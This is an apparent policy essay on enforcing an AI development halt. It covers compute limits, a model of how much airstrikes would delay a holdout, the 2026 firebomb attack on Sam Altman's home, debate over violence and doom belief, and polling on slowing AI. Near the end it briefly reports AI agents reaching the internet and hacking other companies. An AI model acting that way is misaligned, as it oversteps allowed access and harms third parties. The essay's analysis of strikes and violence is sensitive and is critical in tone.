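On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on monitoring computing power (*backslashN's Shortform*). Another user concluded that covert projects would be easier than planners had assumed and that a pause could not last as long. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's strongest models probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the answer depends on how much computing power the dangerous abilities require.

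Nesov is right that the table describes today's frontier models, not superintelligence. Nobody knows how much more computing power superintelligence would take, but if it took a hundred times more with today's methods, the times in the table would be about two and a half years longer at the sixfold rate, four years longer at the threefold rate and twenty-five years longer if research slows to 20%.

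The sixfold rate probably could not continue under a halt, because finding better methods also takes a lot of computing power. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimated that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $110 million, roughly 1% of that spending. Much of the rest presumably went to serving customers and running experiments. A holdout with a single cluster could repeat the last published training method, but would struggle to improve on it as fast as the whole industry does now.

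Whether force can work therefore depends heavily on the treaty's limits on research. If research continues at the threefold rate, a coalition has perhaps five years before its targets shrink from conspicuous complexes to something that fits in an ordinary room. If the limits hold progress to 20% a year, it has about thirty years, which is how long Yudkowsky thought the safety research might take.

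Limits based on what a model can do would not become outdated in this way. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies set common limits partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan welcomed the idea, though he thought basing a limit on loss had drawbacks. Such a limit could help companies that want to slow down together, but they would have to let others measure their models. A coalition deciding whether to bomb a hidden cluster could not measure any model inside it.

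### What a strike could achieve early and late in a halt

Suppose a strike destroys most of a holdout's chips, an embargo keeps it from replacing them, and it still has its code and data. It can start again immediately with what is left and train for longer, or wait for better methods and train for a shorter time. If it waits t years, a run that would have taken three months now finishes after

t + 0.25 / (f · rᵗ)

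years, where f is the share of its chips that survived and r is the yearly saving from better methods. The table gives the delay if the holdout chooses the waiting time that lets it finish soonest.

| Share of chips destroyed | Delay if r = 1.2 | Delay if r = 3 | Delay if r = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 90% | 2.3 years | 1.6 years | 1.1 years |
| 99% | 14 years | 3.7 years | 2.4 years |

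A strike that destroys nearly all the chips delays the program by two to fourteen years, depending on how well governments have restrained research, but one that misses half of them achieves almost nothing. Iraq took about a decade to come close to building a bomb after the strike on Osirak, so delays of several years are realistic when the attackers hit the right target.

A strike may also make the holdout give up. Syria apparently gave up after being bombed, Iraq did not, and nobody knows about Iran. With so little evidence, a reasonable guess is that a strike early in a halt has a 20% to 60% chance of making the holdout give up. Suppose the halt has to last thirty years, and the strike delays a holdout that doesn't give up by one to four years. If the risk is spread evenly over the halt, the strike removes between 23% and 65% of the danger from that project.

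Late in a halt, when a hundred chips are enough, the main problem is finding them. If intelligence services locate between one in fifty and one in ten hidden clusters, and each strike works as well as one early in the halt, bombing would remove only about 0.5% to 6.5% of the danger. It could increase the danger if it drives the remaining projects further underground or ends inspections that were still working.

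In the earlier model, with a 20% chance of a nuclear war that kills 60% of humanity, an early strike lowers expected deaths if the holdout's chance of causing extinction would otherwise meet a threshold of between 17% and 37%. For a late strike, the threshold is between 68% and 96%. Someone nearly certain of doom could therefore keep supporting strikes long after strikes had become almost ineffective. People with moderate estimates could support them only at the start, which would give them a reason to bomb before sanctions and diplomacy had been given much time.

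## State force and individual violence after the attack of April 2026

The attackers considered so far were all states. Early on April 10, 2026, a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set fire to a driveway gate. Later that morning, police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where security staff said he had threatened to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. Police found papers on him about human extinction. Some opponents of AI regulation argued that people who believe in near-certain doom are bound to end up endorsing violence.

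### The charges and the suspect's stated fear

Federal prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to twenty years in prison, and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes incendiary devices. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) lists the state charges, which include attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder. The alleged victims are Altman and a security guard, and the state charges carry 19 years to life, according to the Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026).

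The evidence of his motive comes mainly from those papers, which the FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026) described in the *Criminal Complaint*. One part was titled "Some more words on the matter of our impending extinction". In another, he allegedly wrote that if he was going to advocate for others to kill, he "must lead by example". The federal prosecutor said he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama had meant to change public policy or coerce officials (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026).

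Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to attempted murder in May. His public defender said he had a history of autism and mental illness, and accused prosecutors of "turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that in June police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned his hotel and might have been a co-conspirator. On July 8 a judge set a preliminary hearing for August 19, and the defense said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). No court had yet ruled on his actions or motives.

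He had also used the public Discord forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt. PauseAI (2026) condemned the attack and said he had no role in the group. He had joined the forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had flagged one as ambiguous and warned him. Fortune (2026) quoted a December 2025 post linked to him: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." The Decoder (2026) reported that a moderator banned him after the attack and began deleting his messages, which the group called its standard procedure. The television station KRDO reported that he had also talked to the hosts of an AI podcast about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to the man accused of killing the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare.

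A message about every three weeks is weak evidence that PauseAI influenced him. His papers are stronger evidence that a fear of extinction did. But if his lawyer is right about the psychosis, they may be of little use in predicting how other people with the same fear will behave.

### The argument from belief to violence

Critics had linked the belief that AI will kill everyone to violence before the attack. In *Terrorism is bad actually*, nablatheta describes people who suggest that believers must not be serious, because anyone who really expected AI to kill everyone would be bombing data centers. After April 10, others used the attack as evidence that the belief is dangerous. Together, these arguments count against believers whether or not they commit violence.

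The reasoning has three premises: AI development will almost certainly kill everyone, it is right to kill a few people to save everyone else, and attacking the people or companies that build AI would help to save everyone. A high estimate of the probability of catastrophe supplies only the first premise, as it did in the argument for airstrikes.

Near-certainty also matters less here than the critics suppose. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and decides by counting expected deaths would expect 400 million of them. That person would approve of an act that killed one person if it reduced the risk by more than one part in 400 million. At 99%, the figure is about one part in eight billion. Nobody can measure effects that small, so either person could convince themselves that almost any act was justified. This is a good reason not to let individuals use such sums to decide whether to kill, but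 the problem is not special to people who are nearly certain of doom. Any objection to Yudkowsky on these grounds also applies to the median respondent in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.

The argument that anyone who believes AI threatens human survival ought to support attacks on AI companies would apply to Altman too. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recalled that in 2015 he had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", yet nobody concludes from this that he ought to support attacks on his own company. A few hours after the attack, he asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric", while granting that fear about AI is justified.

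Some critics treat the danger of believing in near-certain AI doom as a reason to think the belief false. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, posted three days after the attack, Yudkowsky ridicules this as an appeal to consequences. He is right, since whether a superintelligence would kill people does not depend on how anyone might react to the claim.

A more careful critic can object to spreading the belief, whether or not it is true, because somebody unstable will eventually act on it. Yudkowsky replies that the leaders of a movement should ask their followers to behave, but that nobody can expect them to succeed every time, given how common mental illness is. If the chance of one violent listener were enough to forbid a warning, nobody could warn the public about any grave danger. This is a strong defense of saying that AI might kill everyone. It is a weaker defense of what Yudkowsky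 also told the public in 2023, that he had no realistic plan and expected everyone to die, because a desperate listener could take that to mean that lawful action was pointless.

### Force that people can predict and avoid

In 2023 Yudkowsky objected to calling lawful force "violence", and in his 2026 essay he explains how he thinks the two differ. In a well-run state, he argues, force comes from a few sources whose rules people can learn, so they know how to avoid it. Someone who pays his taxes, for example, does not get shot. Yudkowsky accepts that laws can still be terribly unjust, such as one that makes a peasant hand over two thirds of his harvest, but the peasant at least knows what he must do to be left alone. If private individuals also use force, each according to his own judgment, nobody can know whom to obey. Yudkowsky wants Altman to face only the same city, county, state and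 national authorities as before, with one added rule that forbids anyone from building a superintelligence.

He also argues that only a universal ban could work. Stopping one coal plant makes the world slightly cooler a century later, but he writes that shutting down 5% of AI research would not prevent 5% of the deaths, because everyone would still die, only slightly later. If Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, tried to close it, Google would replace him. If Google's founders closed it, its researchers would join other companies. Yudkowsky made the same point about a proposed national ban on new data centers, telling its proposers that a superintelligence could kill Americans just as easily from abroad. They later added a clause against exporting chips to countries without similar rules.

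A commenter under the essay thought this too sweeping. They argued that if Google was leading the race and its AI laboratory closed, the world might gain some months to pass laws or make progress on safety, and that several local measures could add up to a broader agreement. This is a fair correction, since delay has some value even when it doesn't solve the problem, but it applies to lawful measures. Another commenter replied that some local efforts help build a coalition for global ones, while political violence makes that harder.

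Yudkowsky's test also applies to the airstrike he proposed. A government that has received a clear warning can avoid the strike by shutting down its data center, so the force is predictable and avoidable for that government. People who work in the data center or live beside it cannot avoid the strike by obeying any rule, and neither could the victims of a nuclear war. The 2025 draft treaty makes the force less predictable because it does not guarantee a final warning. To meet his standard, a strike would need published limits, an inspection, a deadline and time for people to leave.

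### Whether "it would not work" is enough

Yudkowsky's essay mainly argues that individual violence would be ineffective. He asks how certain a parent must be that a child has terminal cancer before killing puppies, and answers that certainty makes no difference because killing puppies does not cure cancer. He recognizes that people in his movement may be good people with morals, but he expects some readers to find this unconvincing, and he tells all of them that violence "would not work."

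Another commenter pointed out that the analogy is too easy, because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas Altman has some influence on the race to build AI. An attacker probably thinks that removing a cause of the race will slow it. The commenter suggested comparing the attacker to a man who bombs nuclear power plants to end cancer because he associates radiation with the disease, and so has a theory, though a bad one, of how the bombing would help.

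In his alleged papers, Moreno-Gama reportedly wanted others to follow his example, so the objection that one executive can be replaced does not fully answer him. A campaign of intimidation might conceivably frighten some people out of the field, but it would more likely drive the work into guarded, secret facilities, much as the attack on Osirak drove Iraq's nuclear program into secrecy. It would also probably persuade governments to treat everyone who wants a halt as a threat. Governments regard AI as a military priority, and one commenter observed that private fighters would end up facing the American and Chinese armed forces, which would be much harder than winning a legislative vote.

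The claim that individual violence would not help is probably true, and it is useful to say so to someone who is tempted by violence. But it is not a sufficient objection on its own, because it is a prediction about politics and gives people who disagree with it no other reason to stop. The people most likely to disagree are those whose judgment is worst. The problem is more serious when violence is judged by counting lives, because even a small benefit would then defeat the objection.

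Yudkowsky also holds a separate moral view, which he set out in an older essay, *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. The essay argues that people easily deceive themselves into thinking that a terrible act serves the greater good, so they should keep to the rule against it even when breaking it seems right. A commenter reports that when people on Twitter asked whether terrorism would be worthwhile if it worked, Yudkowsky denied having said it would be and linked to the essay. Its argument fits this case well, since someone convinced that the world will end unless he kills a stranger should take that conclusion as a sign that his reasoning has gone wrong.

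The same commenter noticed that many people become uneasy when they hear a long argument that terrorism would fail, and want to hear simply that it is wrong. Their unease is reasonable. If a man explains at length why robbing a bank would be unprofitable, his listeners will wonder what he would do if it became profitable. Other people in AI safety did say plainly that trying to murder Altman was evil. nablatheta gives the reason most clearly. Nearly everyone thinks their own cause is the most important one, and some of them are right, but if they all used violence, nobody could settle disputes by argument, in court or at elections. On this view, violence fails largely because it is wrong. Sympathetic people turn against a violent movement to protect a rule that keeps them all safe. The moral and practical claims support each other, but the moral one comes first, since violence would start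 to work if people stopped caring about the rule.

This moral reason also limits what states may do. If a private person may not kill based on his own estimate, a single government needs to justify bombing another country based on its own. Governments can gather intelligence, negotiate and give warnings, and they answer to their voters or at least to other governments, but those differences matter much less when a government strikes alone and in haste. nablatheta concedes that there is no monopoly on force between states and that agreements among them ultimately depend on the strength of the signatories. The objection to vigilantes therefore applies much more to a state acting alone than to a coalition acting under published rules.

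### Arbitrary states and justified rebels

A commenter from Russia said that living there had at first made the distinction between lawful and unlawful force seem unintuitive. He wrote that Russian legislators draft some laws so that everyone breaks them, which lets the authorities punish whomever they like and call it the rule of law. His example was the fraud statute, which he said covers almost any commercial activity and which prosecutors used against the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Under such a government, people can't reliably avoid force by obeying the law.

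Yudkowsky had said that he was describing a well-run state, "not all actual countries", so the example does not refute him. But it matters for a worldwide ban, because governments of this kind would have to enforce the ban at home, and China would be one of the two leading powers under the November 2025 draft. A government that wanted to jail an inconvenient scientist could easily use a vague offense such as "pursuing superintelligence". The draft's numerical limits are better, since an honest person can tell whether he owns more than sixteen H100 chips.

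The Russian commenter did not conclude that dissidents should turn to violence. He wrote that before the invasion of Ukraine, dissidents usually thought that Putin's people were better at violence and that ordinary Russians would never support an opposition that started it.

Another commenter accepted that predictable punishment is better than vigilante justice, but saw no argument for treating all state force as the first and all other force as the second. In the commenter's view, Parliament's use of force against King Charles I in the English Civil War was legitimate because it defended rules that the king was breaking, not because Parliament was already part of the state. The American colonists likewise said they were defending rights that English law had long recognized. States can break their own rules, and when they also close off every remedy, people may have a right to resist.

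This is a sound objection to the view that whatever a state does is lawful and whatever its opponents do is not, but it gives almost no support to a lone attacker. Parliament and the Continental Congress were assemblies that claimed to represent the public, gave reasons for what they did and took responsibility for governing afterwards. A person who attacks an executive at night represents nobody and offers no rules that the victim could have followed. People who want a halt can still campaign, vote, sue and lobby, and some have already influenced proposed laws.

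### What research on violent and peaceful movements found

Yudkowsky writes that statistics show nonviolent movements to be more successful at reaching their stated goals, especially in countries with functioning police. He cites no study. The best-known evidence comes from the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, who studied 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 that sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. They classed 53% of the nonviolent campaigns as successful, against 26% of the violent ones. Max Abrahms studied 28 groups on the American government's list of terrorist organizations and found that they had achieved 7% of their policy goals.

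A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay who had reviewed the research on protests was 90% confident that peaceful protests work, 80% confident that violent ones don't, and only 40% confident that violence backfires. He gave some weight to a 2021 meta-analysis by Orazani and colleagues, which pooled laboratory experiments and found a strong effect in favor of nonviolence, but he doubted how well such experiments predict real politics. He found no good evidence on what happens when a mostly peaceful movement has a few violent members. PauseAI and similar groups would have been in that situation if the suspect had really been one of their activists.

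Other commenters rejected much of this evidence. One argued that researchers don't want to write papers showing that violence works and that reviewers don't want to approve them. Successful groups may also escape the terrorist label, because people remember the American revolutionaries as founders of a country and the losers of other uprisings as terrorists. The same commenter noted that several former members of the Weathermen, an American group that planted bombs in the 1970s, later held sought-after university posts. Someone replied that their careers don't show whether the group achieved its aims. Yudkowsky's qualification about functioning police also excludes colonial America and the Russia of 1917.

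Success rates are also hard to compare. People often take up arms because a government has already crushed peaceful protest, so violent campaigns may fail more often partly because they face harsher opponents. Given these problems, the research supports the modest conclusion that peaceful movements usually do better, and Yudkowsky's appeal to "the numbers" makes the evidence sound more settled than it is. None of the studies concerns a lone attacker who hopes to bring about a treaty. But a treaty that must last for decades needs the willing cooperation of many governments, and it is hard to see how attacks on their citizens would help secure that cooperation.

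Yudkowsky also notes that some accelerationists, people who want AI to advance as fast as possible, had publicly taunted believers in doom for not being violent. He argues that they would not do this if they thought violence would hurt their own side. The inference is reasonable but weak, since people also post taunts for fun, and a commenter pointed out that one of the posts he quoted was a joke making the same point as his own.

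### Grievances that have nothing to do with extinction

Four days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired 13 rounds into the house of Ron Gibson, a city councilman in Indianapolis who had supported a data center in his district. A note under his doormat read "No Data Centers". The note did not mention extinction, and people can oppose data centers over noise, electricity use or the jobs that AI may replace.

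Attacks over new technology are also much older than the idea of superintelligence. English textile workers broke machines in 1811, and Theodore Kaczynski mailed bombs to scientists and executives for 17 years. *Stop the Machines*, a book by the scholar Mauro Lubrano, distinguishes between grievances about work and inequality, grievances about the loss of meaning and identity, and the fear that technology threatens humanity itself. The suspect's papers fit the last category. Even if everyone stopped believing in AI doom, the other grievances would remain, and some would grow as AI spread.

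Such anger may be especially likely to turn against individuals when AI is the cause. When an automated system costs someone a job or refuses a benefit, it can be impossible to say who made the decision. The designers never heard of the person affected, and the manager only bought the software. People may instead blame someone or something visible, such as a famous chief executive, a local politician who approved a building, or the building itself. This is a theory based on earlier movements and a handful of recent cases, and nobody has tested it on a representative sample.

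In earlier conflicts over technology, people tended to turn to violence when they saw a serious harm and believed they had no legitimate way left to stop it. Someone who thinks AI is very likely to cause a catastrophe can still believe that legitimate methods could prevent it. Governments would encourage people to lose faith in those methods if they treated every opponent of AI as a potential terrorist, and so would campaigners if they told their followers that no law could pass in time.

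## How the airstrike sentence affected views of halt advocacy

Within days of the TIME article, people who shared Yudkowsky's fear of AI were arguing whether he had helped or harmed their cause. Some thought his bluntness would make it possible to discuss a halt seriously. Others expected the airstrike sentence to make everyone who wanted to slow AI look fanatical.

### The first weeks

The article reached the White House almost immediately. At a press briefing on March 30, 2023, Fox News reporter Peter Doocy told the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about an expert's warning that without an indefinite pause on AI development, "literally everyone on Earth will die." The White House (2023) transcript records laughter, and Jean-Pierre remarked on Doocy's delivery. When he said the warning sounded crazy and asked whether it was, she replied that "there's a comprehensive process in place."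 She had given a similar answer a moment earlier, when he asked about the six-month letter.

Doocy did not mention airstrikes, and neither did Asher (2023), who reported on the briefing for The Independent. People in the room laughed at the prediction, and partly at Doocy's phrasing, so Yudkowsky would probably have got the same reaction if his article had not mentioned bombing.

The airstrike sentence dominated some of the press coverage. VICE was the most hostile, running a headline that portrayed Yudkowsky as preferring nuclear war to advanced AI. But its writer also thought it "asinine" to suppose that one nuclear superpower could persuade another to stop working on AI, and called existing systems "stochastic parrots", meaning programs that imitate language without understanding it. Someone with those views would have dismissed a peaceful treaty too. Futurism's headline, preserved in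 the Lifeboat Foundation's repost, *Machine Learning Expert Calls for Bombing Data Centers* (2023), was harsher than its article, which ended by telling readers that Yudkowsky's "take may be worth a listen." The trade publication DatacenterDynamics used his own words as its headline.

The attention also brought Yudkowsky a larger audience. A TIME profile of him later that year described "something of a media blitz", including the TED talk and an appearance on the podcast of Dan Crenshaw, a Republican congressman.

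### A split among people worried about AI

On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader of the article reported breaking down in tears and wanted to shut everything down. Another expected it to "just alienate people" and thought speeding up safety research would be more persuasive than demanding long bans. A third replied that friends outside the movement had been growing more worried for months, and that anyone who had tried ChatGPT could see the danger in a powerful technology that its makers didn't understand. One commenter was encouraged that Jeff Bezos had just followed Yudkowsky on Twitter.

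Critics thought the article came at a bad time, less than five months after the collapse of FTX. One commenter wrote that it was time to reject "naive utilitarianism", in which people do "crazy-sounding stuff" because a quick calculation favors it. A more forgiving commenter wrote that someone who is 99% sure of doom, and knows that most experts disagree, should be very cautious about acting on that belief. But Yudkowsky, this commenter argued, had only made a recommendation to governments, which would also hear from other experts.

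The two sides also disagreed about the risk itself. A commenter who put it below 20% supported treaties but called a plan to bomb Chinese data centers "absolutely insane". Someone replied that even a 15% risk of extinction should make people far more afraid of AI than of nuclear war. On LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded, one user found it very strange that the difference between 10% and 90% could decide the matter. By the earlier break-even figures, it does for a strike on Russia but not for one on North Korea.

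Another LessWrong user feared that the public would hear "unilaterally bomb data centers" when Yudkowsky meant an international coalition enforcing a treaty, since simple messages spread faster than complicated ones. Yet another predicted that if a nuclear war started over AI alignment (the effort to make AI pursue the goals its makers intend), the survivors would think worse of the word "alignment" than people now think of "eugenics", and with better reason.

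One commenter in those threads thought the group of people worried about AI was becoming too large and varied for a single article to discredit them all, and that forecast has held up well. Another warned that if a few years passed without a disaster, the public would conclude that the alarmists had overreacted. Something like this happened for a while. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* recalls that after the alarm of 2023, "we moved on" and began using AI for work, school and children's birthday parties. On this account, people lost interest because they got used to AI, and talk of airstrikes played no part.

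Some experts did think that extreme views had done damage. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), held between March 2023 and February 2024, 17 AI safety experts were asked what mistakes their movement had made. Common answers included "putting people off by pushing weird or extreme views" and calling for an unhelpful pause. The timing is consistent with a reaction to the TIME article, but the summary does not link either complaint to it, and members of the movement had been saying strange things in public for years. Nobody from Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, was available to give its side.

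### "Bomb the data centers" as a label

Opponents soon attributed Yudkowsky's proposal to everyone who shared his worry. Haldar began his attack on Yudkowsky's interviews with "The AI doomers are everywhere, and they want to start blowing up stuff", but then described only Yudkowsky as wanting airstrikes. A reader commenting at Human Progress, a newsletter optimistic about technology, complained that some "leading figures" had moved quickly from calling AI risky to demanding extraordinary measures, and gave Yudkowsky as the example.

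The word "doomer" predates the article, and Bloomberg had already applied it to Yudkowsky. According to Palladium's *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, opponents coined the word, and it is now the only widely understood name for the people it describes, who gave up "AI safety" and then "AI alignment" after outsiders took over those names. Using one label for all of them made it easy to blame a signatory of the six-month letter for a proposal the letter never made. It is fairer to blame MIRI, whose draft treaty authorizes military attacks.

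The Dossier made a broader version of the charge in 2026, one that does not depend on the airstrike sentence. It blamed the utilitarian ethics that it says most AI safety advocates accept. On that view, a larger harm justifies a more extreme response, so even a modest probability of extinction could justify almost anything once petitions have failed. The Dossier acknowledged that the movement's leaders had condemned violence, but said none of them had answered this argument. Yudkowsky had answered it in his older essay, where he told people to keep to the rule against terrible acts even when breaking it seems right. His readers may not find that answer convincing, and he has never offered it as a limit on what states may do.

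### How halt groups responded

Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht two months after the article came out. Goldman (2026) reports in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that the group took its name from the six-month letter and that the letter's publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is now its largest funder. Holly Elmore, who runs the separate American organization, told Goldman that it vets volunteers and tightly controls its message to avoid any association with extreme views.

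She also expelled two members, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who wanted to commit civil disobedience. They founded a rival group, Stop AI, in 2024. In late 2025 Kirchner allegedly assaulted a fellow leader during a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Callers told police that he had threatened to murder people at OpenAI's offices. He was still missing the following April. Stop AI said it had removed both founders and remained committed to nonviolence.

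Both groups still faced questions after the April 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticized both, told Goldman that Elmore never advocates violence but keeps "raising the stakes about doom", and that such talk can radicalize anxious young people. This objection is to the prediction of extinction, so PauseAI would not meet it by renouncing airstrikes, and it cannot renounce the prediction without giving up its main reason for wanting a halt.

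A rule against violence by members also leaves open what governments should do about a country that defies a halt. MIRI has continued to address this publicly. Its draft treaty includes limits and inspections along with the use of force, and the 2025 book again said that nations must be prepared to bomb unregistered data centers, even at the risk of nuclear war. One hostile reviewer called the book's policies "basically nonsense".

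The Future of Life Institute left the question of military enforcement out of its October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it would be safe and "strong public buy-in". Scher and colleagues write that tens of thousands of people signed. A later declaration of policy priorities had similarly broad appeal, and the institute's head of communications told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that no other issue had put Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders on the same side. The newspaper added that these new allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears.

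Silence about enforcement probably helps advocates build a coalition for a halt, but it postpones an argument they will have to win later. Signing the 2025 statement is not evidence that a person would accept airstrikes, sanctions or even intrusive inspections. If governments ever negotiate a ban, its opponents will raise enforcement at once, and supporters who have never thought about it may back out.

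Other advocates ask for less than a halt. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 six writers, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who had worked on the scenario *AI 2027*, proposed stretching the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so". Some people who share the worry think a popular movement is itself a mistake. Shortly before the 2025 book appeared, Leicht warned in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that the field was "summoning spirits it cannot control".

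### Support for slowing or stopping AI since 2023

The article does not seem to have made concern about extinction disreputable, since prominent people and governments voiced similar concerns in the months that followed. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. That November, 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which raised concerns about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026).

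Neither document asked for a halt, so the article could still have hurt support for one. *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* reports that none of the chief executives of the leading American AI companies accepted an invitation to sign the 2025 statement. Commercial interest is enough to explain this, because the proposed ban would have ended their most important projects, while signing the 2023 statement required nothing of them.

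Yudkowsky became more prominent. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes the 2025 book as an instant bestseller praised by Whoopi Goldberg, Steve Bannon and Yoshua Bengio (So8res is the username of his co-author, Nate Soares). Congressman Brad Sherman held up the book in the chambers of Congress in January 2026. The three writers have every reason to list the book's successes, but less friendly publications took it seriously too. Lawfare, a site about national security law, published a long review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025). In September 2026 the left-wing outlet Zeteo ran an essay, *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (Soares, 2026), and announced a skeptic's reply for the next day. The idea had once drawn laughter in the White House press room, but by then it was a subject of ordinary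 debate.

In November 2026, Claims Journal reported that Public Citizen and other nonprofits had sued five companies in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models (*OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development*). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite warnings by the companies' own leaders. They seek a halt without invoking Yudkowsky's authority or proposing any force beyond a court order, though a California court's order would not stop a laboratory in Beijing.

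Polls had shown public support for caution from the start. About 60% of Americans supported the six-month pause in 2023, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of American voters agreed with the one-sentence statement on extinction. In October 2026, the polling organization AP-NORC published *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, which found that majorities of both parties held that view. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI*, from Our World in Data, cited a September poll by Quinnipiac University on threats to human survival.

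| Date | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Should laboratories pause for six months? | About 60% in favor | *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* |
| July 2023 | Should reducing extinction risk from AI be a global priority? | 70% agree | Kestin and Soares |
| September 2026 | Are you concerned that AI could threaten human survival? | 73% somewhat or very | Quinnipiac |
| October 2026 | Is AI developing too fast? | 64% yes, 8% too slowly | AP-NORC |

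The poll questions differ too much to measure a trend, but the answers show that most Americans wanted more caution within months of the article and still do. Support for slowing AI did not collapse, and these figures give little sign that it surged. The larger change since 2023 seems to be that more politicians, organizations and AI company employees are willing to act on a worry the public already had.

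### No polling on force

Pollsters do not seem to have asked whether people would support military action to enforce an AI halt, or strikes on a data center over any danger from AI. The closest questions are about bans and treaties. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) asked Americans whether they supported a global ban on data centers large enough to train AI smarter than humans, but not what should happen to a country that built one. In a survey from CISSM, a security research center at the University of Maryland, 74% of Americans favored a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Respondents read arguments on both sides before answering, which makes the result more meaningful than most. But an agency can enforce a treaty by inspecting factories, and people who support inspections may oppose bombing.

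The best international evidence is discouraging for a halt led by Washington and Beijing. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents chose between pairs of hypothetical policies that differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy if it put safety first, about four times the effect of either other feature. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules.

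People in the two countries that would have to lead an enforcement coalition are the least interested in governing AI jointly, even before force is mentioned. Respondents favored international rules more strongly for AI in warfare, presumably because they could see that the danger crosses borders. A government that wanted public support for a halt would have to persuade voters that the danger from superintelligence does too.

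### Whether the sentence made a difference

Events since 2023 show that the airstrike sentence did not make it impossible to advocate a halt in respectable company, which was the strongest version of the critics' fear. But too much else happened in those years to tell whether halt advocates would now have more or less support if Yudkowsky had never written it.

The three-year-old magazine article is a much weaker explanation for the September and October polls than the events that preceded them. AI had become far more capable and had begun to misbehave in public. Yudkowsky and his co-writers list incidents from the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and hacked other companies. On September 9, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused the company and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His post had 169 million views within a week, according to *The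 Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026).

Much of the anger at AI has nothing to do with extinction either. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in March 2026, before those incidents, that seven in ten Americans thought AI would cut jobs. In a June poll, 49% of respondents supported a moratorium on new data centers and 16% opposed one, though hardly any of the people who disliked data centers knew of one near their home (Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026)). The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that opposition to a local data center rose 12 points within months, while opinions about regulating AI barely changed. If fear of superintelligence were behind that opposition, support for regulating AI should have risen too.

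By December 2026, bombing data centers had become a popular joke. Landymore (2026) reported in *Local Americans Beg Iran to Blow Up the Data Centers* that after an Iranian security official threatened to attack AI data centers if the war resumed, Americans posted the coordinates of unwanted ones in their own towns. A month earlier, voters had approved all but one of 41 local ballot measures restricting data centers. The people making the joke were mostly tired of construction, and nothing suggests that they had Yudkowsky's proposal in mind or would want a real attack. But when ordinary people joke about bombing data centers, it is harder to use the phrase to brand someone an extremist.

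National polls could easily miss even a strong effect of the airstrike sentence on the people who heard about it. If one American in ten heard about it and a fifth of them turned against a halt as a result, support would fall by two percentage points, less than the margin of error of a typical poll of a thousand people. The effect could still matter a great deal if those who turned against a halt included the officials and AI researchers whose cooperation it needs.

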